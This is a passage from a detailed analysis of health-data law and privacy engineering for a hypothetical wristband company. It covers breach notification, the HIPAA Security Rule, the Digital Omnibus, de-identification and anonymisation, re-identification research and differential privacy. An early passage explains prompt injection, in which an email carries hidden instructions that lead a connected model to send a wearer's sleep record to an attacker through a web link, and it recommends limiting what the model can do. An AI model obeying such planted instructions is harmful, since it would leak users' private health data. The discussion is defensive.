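Connectors increase the damage that one error can do. If a wearer gives a chatbot access to her health records, email and calendar, a single fault could expose all three. A safer connector would read only the types of data needed to answer a question and would lose access after a set time.

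Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and can confuse the two. Suppose a wearer connects her email to the model and asks whether late meetings affect her sleep. An attacker's email could contain an instruction to put her sleep record into a web link and open the link. If the model followed the instruction, the attacker would receive the record without breaking into any system.

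No known filter catches every prompt injection, so the company should limit what the model can do. The company's own software, not the model, should decide whose readings to fetch. A model that reads outside content should not be able to send health data anywhere without the wearer's confirmation. Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA mentions prompt injection, but a risk analysis that ignored it would be incomplete.

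### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS published *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, a proposal that would make almost all of the addressable measures compulsory. According to Hunton's *HHS Announces Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule*, organisations would have to encrypt PHI in storage and in transit, divide their networks into segments, and require more than a password to log in (multi-factor authentication). The encryption and login requirements would have limited exceptions.

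Organisations would also need to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how PHI moves through their systems, and update both at least once a year. The inventory and map could help the wristband company find a forgotten prompt log before anyone else finds it.

There are no separate security requirements for AI, but the proposal's explanatory text discusses how the general ones apply. HHS wrote that HIPAA protects PHI in training data and in a regulated organisation's prediction models and algorithm data. It expected the inventory to include AI software that handles PHI, and the risk analysis to consider what PHI an AI tool can access, how much, and who receives the data and the output. For plan (a), the question-answering feature, the company would therefore have to assess the model provider, the log and the screen on which the answer appears.

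HHS had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. The government's regulatory agenda now lists them as a "long-term action" for July 2027, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports. That date is a nonbinding planning estimate, and the existing rule applies in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026).

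#### Industry's objections

Cost is the main objection. HHS itself estimated that compliance would cost $9 billion in the first year, according to Mondaq's *HIPAA Security Rule Still on Track for Finalization*. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports that many of the more than 4,700 public comments criticized the estimates as too low. HHS had allowed two hours for an annual compliance audit. The association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, calculated that a single software developer would need more than 12,700 hours to comply with the whole rule. Its members would bear some of these costs, so it has an interest in a high figure, but two hours seems far too little for a real audit.

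Commenters also objected to the deadline. Most requirements would apply 180 days after the rule took effect, and some hospitals would have to replace equipment that cannot support multi-factor authentication. The association wants at least 18 months for changes on that scale. It also wants requirements that vary with risk, because some small providers have no security staff.

The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) argues that organisations would have to guess what complies. It suggests using the health sector's cybersecurity practices, which HHS develops with industry under a 2015 law. That would make the rule clearer, but the main publications on these practices date from 2023, so HHS would need to update them first.

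#### The case for the rule

HHS gave three reasons for the proposal: a sharp rise in cyberattacks, changes in health technology, and organisations' failure to understand or follow the existing requirements. The rule dates from 2003, and its last significant update was in 2013. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) reports that the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, renewed the pressure on HHS to act. The attack affected about 193 million people. The criminals entered through a remote-access system that did not use multi-factor authentication.

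A mandatory rule would have addressed that weakness. A proper risk analysis under the existing rule should have found it too, which suggests that better enforcement might bring some of the same benefits. But a specific requirement is easier to check than a company's judgement about what is reasonable. The association acknowledges that most of the industry accepted the need for an update and that many commenters supported encryption and multi-factor authentication in principle. The wristband company should adopt both now, because Article 32 very likely requires them for its German wearers' records anyway, and running a weaker system for Americans would save little.

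### A breach of the prompt log

Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 the company confirms that its prompt log was open to the internet for nine days and that an unknown person downloaded it. The log contains email addresses, questions, readings and answers for 7,600 people: 3,000 German wearers, 600 hospital patients and 4,000 US retail customers.

| People affected | Who must receive notice | Latest time |
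|---|---|---|
| 3,000 German wearers | The German regulator | 10:00 on 4 March |
| | The wearers | No fixed date, but without undue delay |
| 600 hospital patients | The hospital, from the company | 30 April |
| | The patients, HHS and possibly the media, from the hospital | 60 days after the hospital discovers the breach |
| 4,000 retail customers | The customers, the FTC and possibly the media | 30 April |

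The American dates are the latest allowed. Both HIPAA and the FTC rule require notice without unreasonable delay, so a company that was ready to give notice by 15 March could not wait until 30 April.

#### The German wearers

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it. If the controller does not have all of this information in time, it can report what it has and add the rest later.

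The company has no office in the EU, so it cannot report to one lead regulator for the whole EU. If some of the 3,000 wearers had moved to Austria, the company would have to notify the Austrian regulator too, according to the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification. Germany divides supervision of private companies among its states, so the company should find out before a breach which state's regulator to contact.

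Article 34 requires the company to notify the wearers if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. This breach almost certainly meets that test, because a stranger now has questions about their health linked to their email addresses. If the log had belonged to the model provider, acting as a processor, the provider would have had to tell the company without undue delay. The company's 72 hours would normally have started when it received that message.

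#### The hospital patients

HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure of unsecured PHI is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data have been compromised. The organisation must consider how sensitive and identifiable the data are, who obtained them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. An unknown person downloaded this log, so the company could not show a low probability of compromise.

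The company has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital then has up to 60 days to tell patients, so in theory patients might not hear until 29 June. But if the company is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days also start on 1 March. Hospitals can avoid this uncertainty by using the business associate agreement to require notice within a few days.

Because the breach affects at least 500 people, the hospital must notify HHS when it notifies the patients. If more than 500 of the patients live in one state, it must also notify prominent media there. The hospital can ask the company to send all these notices, but remains responsible for them.

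#### The retail customers

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers the retail customers' app records. The company must notify the FTC when it notifies the customers, because the breach affects at least 500 people. It must also notify the media in any state where at least 500 residents are affected. If the 4,000 customers were distributed like the US population, about 460 would live in California and fewer in any other state, so the company would not have to notify the media.

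State breach laws can set earlier deadlines. Washington and Florida generally require notice to residents within 30 days, and both laws cover information about a person's physical condition. The company should therefore aim to notify all its US customers by 31 March.

Encryption could have made most of these notices unnecessary. HIPAA and the FTC rule require notice only for breaches of unsecured information, and HHS's guidance uses publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define when data are unreadable, as EHR Association notes. The GDPR also waives notice to individuals if encryption makes the data unintelligible to whoever obtained them. But if the server encrypted its disk and decrypted the log for every visitor, the company would still have to notify everyone, because visitors could read the data.

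### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Under the Council's October 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus, a company would have 96 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to create a high risk, according to KIberblick. The Commission had proposed the same threshold and deadline in November 2025 (LexBlog, 2025). Neither change is law yet, and Article 33's 72-hour deadline still applied in August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

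Under the Council's text, the company would still have to report the leaked prompt log, but the deadline would move from Thursday to 10:00 on Friday 5 March. The change would matter more for smaller incidents. If the company emailed one wearer's step counts to another customer by mistake, it might have to notify the regulator under current law, but probably would not under the Council's text.

Raising the threshold for notifying the regulator to match the one for notifying wearers would reduce paperwork for companies and regulators, but a company that underestimated the risk might then tell neither. Under the current threshold, the regulator also hears about less serious breaches and can order a company to inform the people affected if it disagrees with the company's assessment.

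A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) would reduce that danger by requiring the EDPB to list circumstances in which a breach is or is not likely to create a high risk. The EDPB would also produce a common form for reporting breaches. If the final law includes the list, companies will have less room to decide for themselves that a leak of health data is minor.

The Commission also wanted one EU portal for reporting incidents under several laws. The Council prefers a portal in each member state, as White reports. In the May draft, the EU's cybersecurity agency would run a website that directs companies to the right national portal but cannot accept reports. With a German portal, the wristband company might not have to work out which state regulator to contact. The company would still have to check whether a report there covered wearers living in Austria.

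### When a model repeats training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Suppose the company fine-tuned its sleep coach on wearers' past questions as well as their readings. In one of those questions, a German wearer gave her name and described her heart surgery, and the coach later repeats the question to a stranger. It is unclear whether the company must report this.

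The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure. The company could argue that nobody bypassed its security and that the model generated text as designed. On this view, the company may have broken other GDPR rules, but it has no breach to report.

The argument for reporting is stronger. The definition includes accidental disclosure, and Article 32 requires the company to keep personal data confidential. Careful testing of the model before release does not settle whether a breach occurred. The CJEU held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. Careful testing could therefore help the company avoid a fine, but it would not remove the duty to notify.

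HIPAA's definition of a breach fits this situation better because it does not require a security failure. If a model tuned on the hospital's patient data repeated one patient's record to another patient, HIPAA would presume a breach. HIPAA exempts some accidental disclosures between authorised staff at the same organisation, so the hospital might not have to report the disclosure if only one of its nurses saw the record.

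The FTC rule is less clear. It covers information "in a personal health record", and the company could argue that a sentence produced by a model did not come from such a record. The FTC would probably reply that the company originally took the information from the wearer's record.

Even if the event is a breach, the company may not know how many people to notify. One wearer's question has appeared, but thousands of other wearers contributed to the same training set. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. One confirmed answer would meet that standard for that wearer, but probably not for everyone in the training set. The company should report the confirmed case, test the model for others and update its report if it finds any.

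The Council's October text would require companies to keep certain leftover sensitive data out of a model's answers, but KIberblick's account does not mention whether failing to do so would count as a breach. The EDPB could address this in its proposed list of high-risk breaches. For now, the company should treat any answer that reveals an identifiable wearer's health data to someone else as a breach. If the answer contains only a few pulse values that nobody could link to a person, the company probably has nothing to report, but it should record the incident and its reasons for not reporting it.

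## Making sensor data anonymous or de-identified

If nobody could tell whose readings were in plan (b)'s training set, neither HIPAA nor the GDPR would apply to it, and the company could train on it without asking anyone's permission. HIPAA lets the company call the hospital patients' data de-identified after removing a fixed list of details. The GDPR instead requires the company to show that nobody could realistically identify the German wearers, whatever it has removed. Wristband readings can easily count as de-identified under HIPAA but not as anonymous under the GDPR.

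### Safe harbour

Section 164.514(b) of HIPAA's Privacy Rule offers two ways to de-identify PHI. The simpler one, safe harbour, requires the company to remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates other than the year;
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
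- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle identifiers and device serial numbers;
- biometric identifiers and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify a patient.

Suppose a 91-year-old hospital patient in Seattle wears a band that stores her pulse every second, from 21:40 on 13 February 2027 until 06:00 the next morning. Safe harbour changes one reading from that night as follows:

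| Detail | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Adler | Removed |
| Date of birth | 5 May 1935 | "90 or older" |
| ZIP code | 98103 | 981 |
| Serial number of the band | WB-20417 | Removed |
| Time of the reading | 03:12:07 on 14 February 2027 | 2027, second 19,927 of the recording |
| Pulse | 134 | 134 |

Under HIPAA's safe harbour method, the company may keep the first three digits of the ZIP code because more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. The method does not require the company to change any of the 30,000 pulse values recorded during the night.

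Counting seconds from the start of a recording probably complies, because an elapsed time is not part of a date. It is less clear whether recording bedtimes complies. HHS wrote in its 2012 de-identification guidance that the company must remove anything more specific than the year of an event. A bedtime of 23:40 is more specific than a year, although it does not reveal the day. The company could avoid the question by recording how many minutes earlier or later than usual the patient went to bed.

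Someone may be able to infer the removed dates from a two-year sensor trace. Many people sleep later at weekends, which reveals the days of the week, and most Americans' sleep shifts by an hour when the clocks change in March and November. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers does not cover these patterns.

#### Is a heartbeat a biometric identifier?

The rule gives fingerprints and voiceprints as examples of biometric identifiers but does not define the term. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and its shape differs from person to person. The Canadian company Nymi developed a wristband that used the ECG to confirm who was wearing it, and an ECG used in that way is clearly a biometric identifier.

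It is harder to say whether an ECG is an identifier when a hospital records it to look for a rhythm disorder. A fingerprint is an identifier even when nobody is trying to match it, which suggests that an ECG is too. Researchers have generally not treated ECGs as identifiers. MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection of about 800,000 ECGs from a Boston hospital, keeps the full signals and removes the identifiers attached to them.

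The last item on the list, any other unique characteristic, raises the same question. HHS's guidance describes this as something that distinguishes a person and allows for identification, such as a patient's recorded occupation of "current President of State University". Anyone can look up who holds that job, but no public directory matches heartbeats to names. On this reasoning, an ECG or gait would become an identifying characteristic only once named samples were reasonably easy to find. HHS does not appear to have ruled on either. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further and counts gait patterns as biometric data if they contain identifying information.

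A pulse rate stored once a minute does not record the shape of the heartbeat, so it is very unlikely to count as a biometric identifier. The company would have a stronger legal position using pulse rates and daily figures than using raw signals.

#### Actual knowledge and codes

HHS interprets the actual-knowledge condition narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge about the data in question, and says that knowing of published studies on re-identification is not enough. The company would have such knowledge if, for example, an engineer noticed that one trace belonged to a patient whose collapse during a televised marathon had been in the news.

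Under HIPAA, a company may give each de-identified record a code so that it can find the patient again, but it may not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. This rules out a scrambled version of the patient's email address but allows a random code, provided that the list linking codes to names stays with the organisation that made it. Under the GDPR, the same file would count as pseudonymised, and it would still be personal data for whoever held the list.

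### Expert determination

HIPAA's other method relies on an expert's judgement instead of a list. According to Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019), someone with knowledge and experience of the relevant statistical methods must determine that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The company can then keep details that safe harbour would remove, such as full ZIP codes (TrustAtlas, *De-identification*).

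HIPAA does not define a "very small" risk of re-identification with a number. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) explains that the expert sets the acceptable level of risk based on the data and the setting, and that some experts put a time limit on their certificates because risks change.

Experts usually start by deciding which details a recipient could know from other sources. HHS's guidance suggests considering whether a detail stays the same over time, whether outside sources contain it, and how much it distinguishes a person from others. A birth date scores high on all three, while a single glucose result scores low because the next one will differ and few outsiders will have seen it.

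The expert then sorts patients into groups that share the details a recipient could know. If the smallest group has four people, someone who knows that a neighbour is in it has a one-in-four chance of picking the right record. The expert can merge groups, for example by replacing ages with 20-year bands, until the smallest is large enough. The European Medicines Agency recommends a maximum risk of 0.09 for published clinical reports, or groups of at least about 11. Some HIPAA experts use similar figures. Experts may also estimate how likely the recipient is to try to identify someone. With groups of 12 and a 10% chance of an attempt, the combined risk is about 0.8%.

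Grouping patients whose records match works better for details such as age and sex than for a sensor trace. Almost every patient's minute-by-minute record is unique, so almost every group would contain one person. If the recipient had a named copy of the same trace, the risk of re-identification would be close to 100%. The expert therefore has to judge how likely the recipient is to have such a copy.

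Under plan (b), the wristband company's own retail business would receive the data, and the company already holds copies with patients' names on the hospital's behalf. An expert would probably insist that the retail engineers have no access to the hospital's records, and that the company audit their access.

### The GDPR's test

Under recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to apply this test. Once final, they will replace regulators' 2014 opinion on the subject. The EDPB consulted on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

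Under the EDPB's definition, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. For example, if an advertiser knows only that user 4417 sleeps badly and shows her advertisements for sleeping pills, it has identified her.

The likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The company has to consider the cost and time involved, the technology available, what other information someone could obtain, and whether the law prohibits the attempt. The EDPB limits several arguments that companies like to make:

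- A recipient's promise in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical measures.
- A recipient that lacks the skill to identify people may be able to hire someone who has it.
- Lack of motivation is a poor argument, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- A legal prohibition may not help if there is evidence that likely attackers ignore it.

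The expert who assesses de-identification under HIPAA considers whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify the wearer. Under the EDPB's draft, the company may also have to consider rogue employees, criminals and the wearer's friends, depending on who could realistically get the data. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, for example by gathering scattered public information.

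#### Three criteria

The draft gives three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous. If the data meet all three, the company can treat them as anonymous. If they fail any, the company has to investigate further, but the data may still be anonymous.

*No Record Isolation* means that no combination of values belongs to only one person. Two years of daily figures will almost certainly fail this criterion, because a longer record is more likely to be unique.

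*No Linkage* means that nobody can match the data to other information about the same person. The EDPB suggests that records of patients' physiological states may meet this criterion if many patients have similar values and the state varies over time. A single resting heart rate of 62 fits that description. A two-year series of heart rate readings is much easier to match, especially if the wearer's phone holds a second copy or the wearer posts runs online.

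*No Inference* means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one of the people in the data. General patterns do not count. If a model learns from many wearers that late exercise delays sleep and applies this to a new customer, this reveals nothing about the original wearers. The EDPB contrasts this with 24-hour location tracks, which show where someone lives and works even without a name attached. The wristband does not record location, but a pulse trace could show that someone works nights, and a colleague might recognise the pattern.

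If a company cannot rule out identifying even one unusual person in a dataset, such as a wearer who runs 200 kilometres a week, it must treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless it handles that person's record separately.

### EDPS v SRB

Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it, as the CJEU confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, intervened in Banco Popular Español in June 2017 and had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal*, 2025).

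The SRB asked these people to register with proof of identity and then comment on its preliminary decision. It sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the accounting firm that had valued the bank for the SRB. Each comment carried a random code in place of a name. Only the SRB had the list linking the codes to the people who had registered.

Five people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB had breached its duty to tell people who would receive their personal data. That duty comes from Regulation 2018/1725, which applies rules much like the GDPR's to EU institutions. The SRB challenged this finding in the EU's General Court and won in April 2023. The court held that the EDPS should have examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors. The EDPS appealed.

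The CJEU decided three points:

1. The comments related to their authors. They expressed personal opinions, which are closely linked to the person who holds them, so the EDPS did not need to examine their content, purpose and effect in more detail.
2. Pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If the SRB's measures really prevented Deloitte from identifying the authors, including by checking the comments against other information, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte.
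3. The duty to name recipients depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time it collects them. The SRB knew who the authors were, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whatever Deloitte could work out.

The Court set aside the General Court's judgment for errors on the first and third points and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining arguments. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) describes the Court's approach as relative. An absolute approach would treat data as personal for everyone if anyone could identify the person.

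#### The same file in two organisations

Suppose the wristband company replaces its 20,000 German wearers' names with random codes, keeps the list that matches codes to names, and sends their daily sleep figures to a university for an independent study. The file is personal data for the company, which can look up any code. If the university doesn't have the list and has no realistic way to identify anyone, the file is anonymous for the university. The EDPB's draft discusses a similar transfer from a hospital to a research institute and assesses the data from the institute's position.

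The company still has to tell wearers that the university will receive the file, and it needs a lawful basis for sending it. The university would have no GDPR duties towards the wearers, so a wearer who wanted her record deleted would have to ask the company.

This does not help with plan (a), the question-answering feature. The company identifies each prompt with a random number, and the model provider may not know who is asking. But the provider is a processor acting on behalf of the company, which is the controller, so the EDPB assesses the data from the company's position. The prompts are personal data for the provider because they are personal data for the company, since otherwise companies could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing.

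If the provider kept prompts for its own purposes, its own ability to identify the wearers would matter. It could argue that it cannot identify them, but a name, an employer or a rare illness in a prompt would weaken that argument.

### Pseudonymisation guidance and Article 25a

The EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, and was still revising them in February 2026. Under that draft, data remain personal if the controller "or someone else" can link them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*. After the ruling, that is too broad to describe every recipient's position. The EDPB's July draft on anonymisation follows the Court, so for now it is the better guide to whether a recipient holds personal data.

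The Digital Omnibus would write the relative approach into the GDPR, which the Commission wanted to do by changing the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide later, by implementing act, which pseudonymised data no longer count as personal.

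In its October 2026 position, the Council left the definition unchanged and added an Article 25a on pseudonymisation. According to KIberblick, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. A company working on another's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain which techniques are sufficient, and under the Council's June draft, controllers would still be responsible for showing that their techniques work.

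The Council and the Commission differ most on what happens when a recipient passes the data on. Suppose the university in the example cannot identify anyone but sells the file to an insurer that can, because it has its own customers' step counts. Under the Commission's wording, the file would not become personal data for the university merely because a later recipient could identify people. Under the Council's wording, the sale would be processing of personal data, and the June draft's recitals apply this to both seller and buyer. The EDPB interprets the existing case law the same way. The Council's version would give the university a reason to find out what data a buyer holds before selling the file.

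Article 25a would therefore mostly confirm existing law. It would help organisations that receive coded data, because they could rely on the article instead of a judgment about bank shareholders. It would not give the wristband company any more freedom in handling the readings it collects itself.

### What re-identification studies have found

Removing the usual identifiers works fairly well for ordinary medical records. *Harder Than You Think* (Kwok and Lafky, 2011) describes a test in which a team tried to match about 15,000 hospital records that met HIPAA's de-identification standard to commercial marketing data. The team correctly identified two people. However, it could match records only on details such as age, sex and area, because marketing files do not contain heartbeat data.

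*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na et al., 2018) used data from two rounds of a US government health survey in which people wore an activity monitor for up to a week. The researchers combined the movement data into 20-minute blocks and added demographic details such as age, sex and income. They trained a model on data labelled with each person's record number, then tested whether it could match unlabelled data to the right number.

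| Survey round | Adults matched correctly | Children matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 4,478 of 4,720 (94.9%) | 2,120 of 2,427 (87.4%) |
| 2005–2006 | 4,470 of 4,765 (93.8%) | 2,172 of 2,539 (85.5%) |

These figures generously assume that the attacker already has labelled movement data and demographic details for the same people. An employer that ran a step challenge might have something similar, but a stranger who downloaded the file would not. Everyone the model had to match was also in the labelled set, so the study didn't test whether it could detect that a person was missing. The demographic details must also have helped with the matching, since age, sex and income alone would divide 4,720 adults into small groups. The study is good evidence against releasing activity data together with demographics, but weaker evidence that movement alone identifies people.

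*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu et al., 2023) reviewed 72 studies of wearables. The studies typically identified people correctly 86% to 100% of the time. For some sensors, including ECGs, 1 to 300 seconds of recording was enough. Much of this research matches people to a reference recording, as a phone matches its owner's fingerprint, so an attacker using the same method would need a named recording from each person. For most wearers, only the device maker and perhaps a hospital has one.

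*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case, in which the attacker has only partial knowledge and the data may include people the attacker has never seen. On ECGs from 109 people, the attack was about 85% accurate. It wrongly identified 15.6% of unknown people as known and missed 12.8% of known people.

False matches matter more in a larger file. An attacker might have ECGs labeled with the names of 100 people and search for matches among ECGs from 60,000 wearers, including those 100. At the same error rates, the system would flag about 87 of the 100 and about 9,300 other people, so roughly 99 in 100 flags would be wrong. The attacker could require closer matches, which would remove many false matches but also miss more real ones, or use age and sex to narrow the list.

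The EDPB's draft treats unreliable guesses similarly. It concludes that a technique does not identify anyone if it correctly infers one employee's salary but gives no way to tell whose it is. But a technique that reliably identifies a single person in a large file is enough to make the file personal data.

Large sensor models could make it easier to match recordings to people. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2024) describes models that Apple researchers trained on pulse signals and ECGs from about 141,000 people. The models were trained to produce similar numbers from two recordings of the same person and different numbers from recordings of different people. The researchers aimed to predict health conditions, not to identify anyone, but re-identification would require much the same ability. An attacker would still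 need a named recording for comparison.

### How many people share a week of step counts

Even a few daily totals can be distinctive. If the company sorts each day's step count into 15 bands, from "under 1,000" to "14,000 or more", and releases seven days per person, there are 15⁷, or about 171 million, possible weekly patterns. That is nearly 2,850 patterns for each of the company's 60,000 wearers.

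If every pattern were equally likely, each wearer would have about a 0.035% chance of sharing a pattern with someone else, so only about 21 of the 60,000 wearers would have a match and the rest would be unique.

This calculation overstates how many people are unique because it assumes that all 15 bands are equally common and that a person's step counts on different days are independent. But some bands are more common than others, and a person who walks 4,000 steps on Monday will often walk about the same on Tuesday, so real weeks cluster in far fewer patterns.

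A rough correction shows how much this can matter. If the first day can fall in any of the 15 bands, and each later day is equally likely to stay in the previous day's band, move up one or move down one, there are 15 × 3⁶, or 10,935, possible patterns, ignoring the limits at the top and bottom. On average, more than five people would share each pattern, and only about 250 of the 60,000 would have a unique one.

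With a second week of data, more than 99.7% of wearers would be unique again, because fourteen days give 15 × 3¹³ patterns, or about 24 million. Consistent habits therefore delay uniqueness only by days. People with unusual habits become unique sooner than these averages imply. Plan (b) would use up to 730 days.

An attacker can identify someone from a unique pattern of step counts only by matching it to a named record, such as an entry on a public leaderboard. The two records may differ if one came from the person's phone and the other from her fitness band. But the match does not have to be exact, and two years of data could make it possible despite many small differences.

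### What each technique costs in accuracy

#### Aggregation

Averaging sensor data over time still leaves one record per person, so it protects people less than it may seem to. Na and colleagues matched people using data in 20-minute blocks, and even a series of daily totals can be unique to one person. Averaging across people protects them much better because it removes the individual records.

Even group averages can reveal one person's data if the group changes. Suppose a fitness app shows that 21 colleagues slept an average of 7 hours a night last month. One of them leaves the group, and the app recalculates the same month's average for the other 20 as 7.1 hours. The totals are 147 and 142 hours, so the person who left averaged 5 hours. The company can reduce this risk by fixing the groups in advance, setting a minimum group size and not publishing overlapping figures.

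Averaging sensor data across groups causes little loss of accuracy in research on populations. Group averages can still show that sleep shortens with age. They are much less useful for training an AI sleep coach, because they no longer show how a particular person slept after a late run.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different or absent. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, and let M be the method that produces the result. For every set of possible results S, the method must satisfy:

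Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. Unlike HIPAA's safe harbour method, differential privacy guarantees this limit whatever else an attacker knows, including everyone else's readings.

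The idea is close to a test in the EDPB's draft, which compares what someone could infer from two versions of the data, one produced with a person's record and one without it. If the inference works equally well with both, it does not rely on that person's data.

How much accuracy the noise costs depends mainly on the number of people. Suppose the company wants to publish average sleep at ε = 1 and counts each night as between 0 and 12 hours. With a standard method called Laplace noise, the typical error is 12 hours divided by the number of people and by ε:

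| What the company releases | People included | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleep on one night | 6,000 | 7 seconds |
| Average sleep on one night | 20 | 36 minutes |
| One person's sleep on one night | 1 | 12 hours |
| Average sleep on each of 730 nights | 6,000 | 88 minutes per night |

The last row is much less accurate than the first because the same people contribute to all 730 averages, so the company has to divide ε among those averages. More sophisticated privacy accounting would reduce that error considerably. No accounting method would make the third row accurate, because the noise is meant to hide exactly that figure. Differential privacy therefore works well for publishing statistics but poorly for individual traces.

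The company also has to choose whether to protect each night of data or each person's whole record. If it hides only whether the data include any one night, someone may still be able to learn about a wearer from her other 729 nights. For health data, it should protect the whole record, which requires adding more noise.

#### Synthetic data

To make synthetic data, the company would train a program on real records and have it generate records of invented people. These records can preserve sequences that averages lose, such as a raised pulse followed by a bad night, so an AI sleep coach could learn those sequences from them.

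Synthetic records may still reveal real ones. If one wearer had an unusual heart rhythm and the generator learned it closely, a near-copy could appear in the output. The EDPB's draft warns that someone might query synthetic data to infer new information about a particular person. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) tested several generators and found that synthetic data either failed to protect people with unusual records or lost much of its usefulness, and that nobody could predict which records would remain exposed. The tests used ordinary tables, not sensor traces, but a long trace can be unusual in more ways.

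The company can build differential privacy into the synthetic data generator, which guarantees a limit on how much the data can reveal about any one person. However, the added noise tends to blur rare patterns first. A sleep-coaching model may work without those patterns, but a model that detects dangerous heart rhythms needs them.

Synthetic data created without any wearers' records do not need to be anonymized. Kodathala and colleagues tested their broker with data for invented people. Such data are useful for checking whether software works, but a model cannot learn anything about sleep from them that the people who designed the data did not already know.

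### The company's two-year training set

For the hospital's 5,000 patients, safe harbour is a realistic option if the hospital's agreement permits de-identification. The company could keep the six daily figures, number the days from 1 to 730, express bedtimes relative to each patient's usual one, and then use the result to train its retail sleep coach. If it wanted minute-by-minute values or actual dates, it should hire an expert. HIPAA does not prohibit a recipient outside its scope from trying to re-identify the patients. California generally does, and it requires contracts for the sale or licensing of such data to prohibit re-identification.

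HIPAA's tests don't determine whether the 35,000 retail customers' data is de-identified, because Washington's act has its own definition. The data must not be reasonably linkable to a consumer or her device, and the company must publicly commit not to re-identify it and bind recipients by contract. Removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers from a unique two-year record might not meet that definition, so the company should not assume that data de-identified under HIPAA is exempt from Washington's consent rules.

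The German wearers' training set would very probably remain personal data. Because the company wants to use the data itself, it has to judge whether it could identify the wearers with the information it holds. It keeps the original records so that wearers can see their history, and it could match a two-year record to its original in seconds. Deleting the originals would prevent this matching, but wearers would lose their history and the training set would still contain unique records.

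The company also needs a lawful ground for anonymising the data, because anonymisation is a use of health data. The EDPB presumes that the original ground covers anonymisation only if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. Consent to sleep scores is not enough, so the company should keep its separate consent request for plan (b) and describe the data there as pseudonymised. The EDPB tells controllers not to use words such as "de-identified" when people are still identifiable, even though an American lawyer might correctly use that word for the same file.

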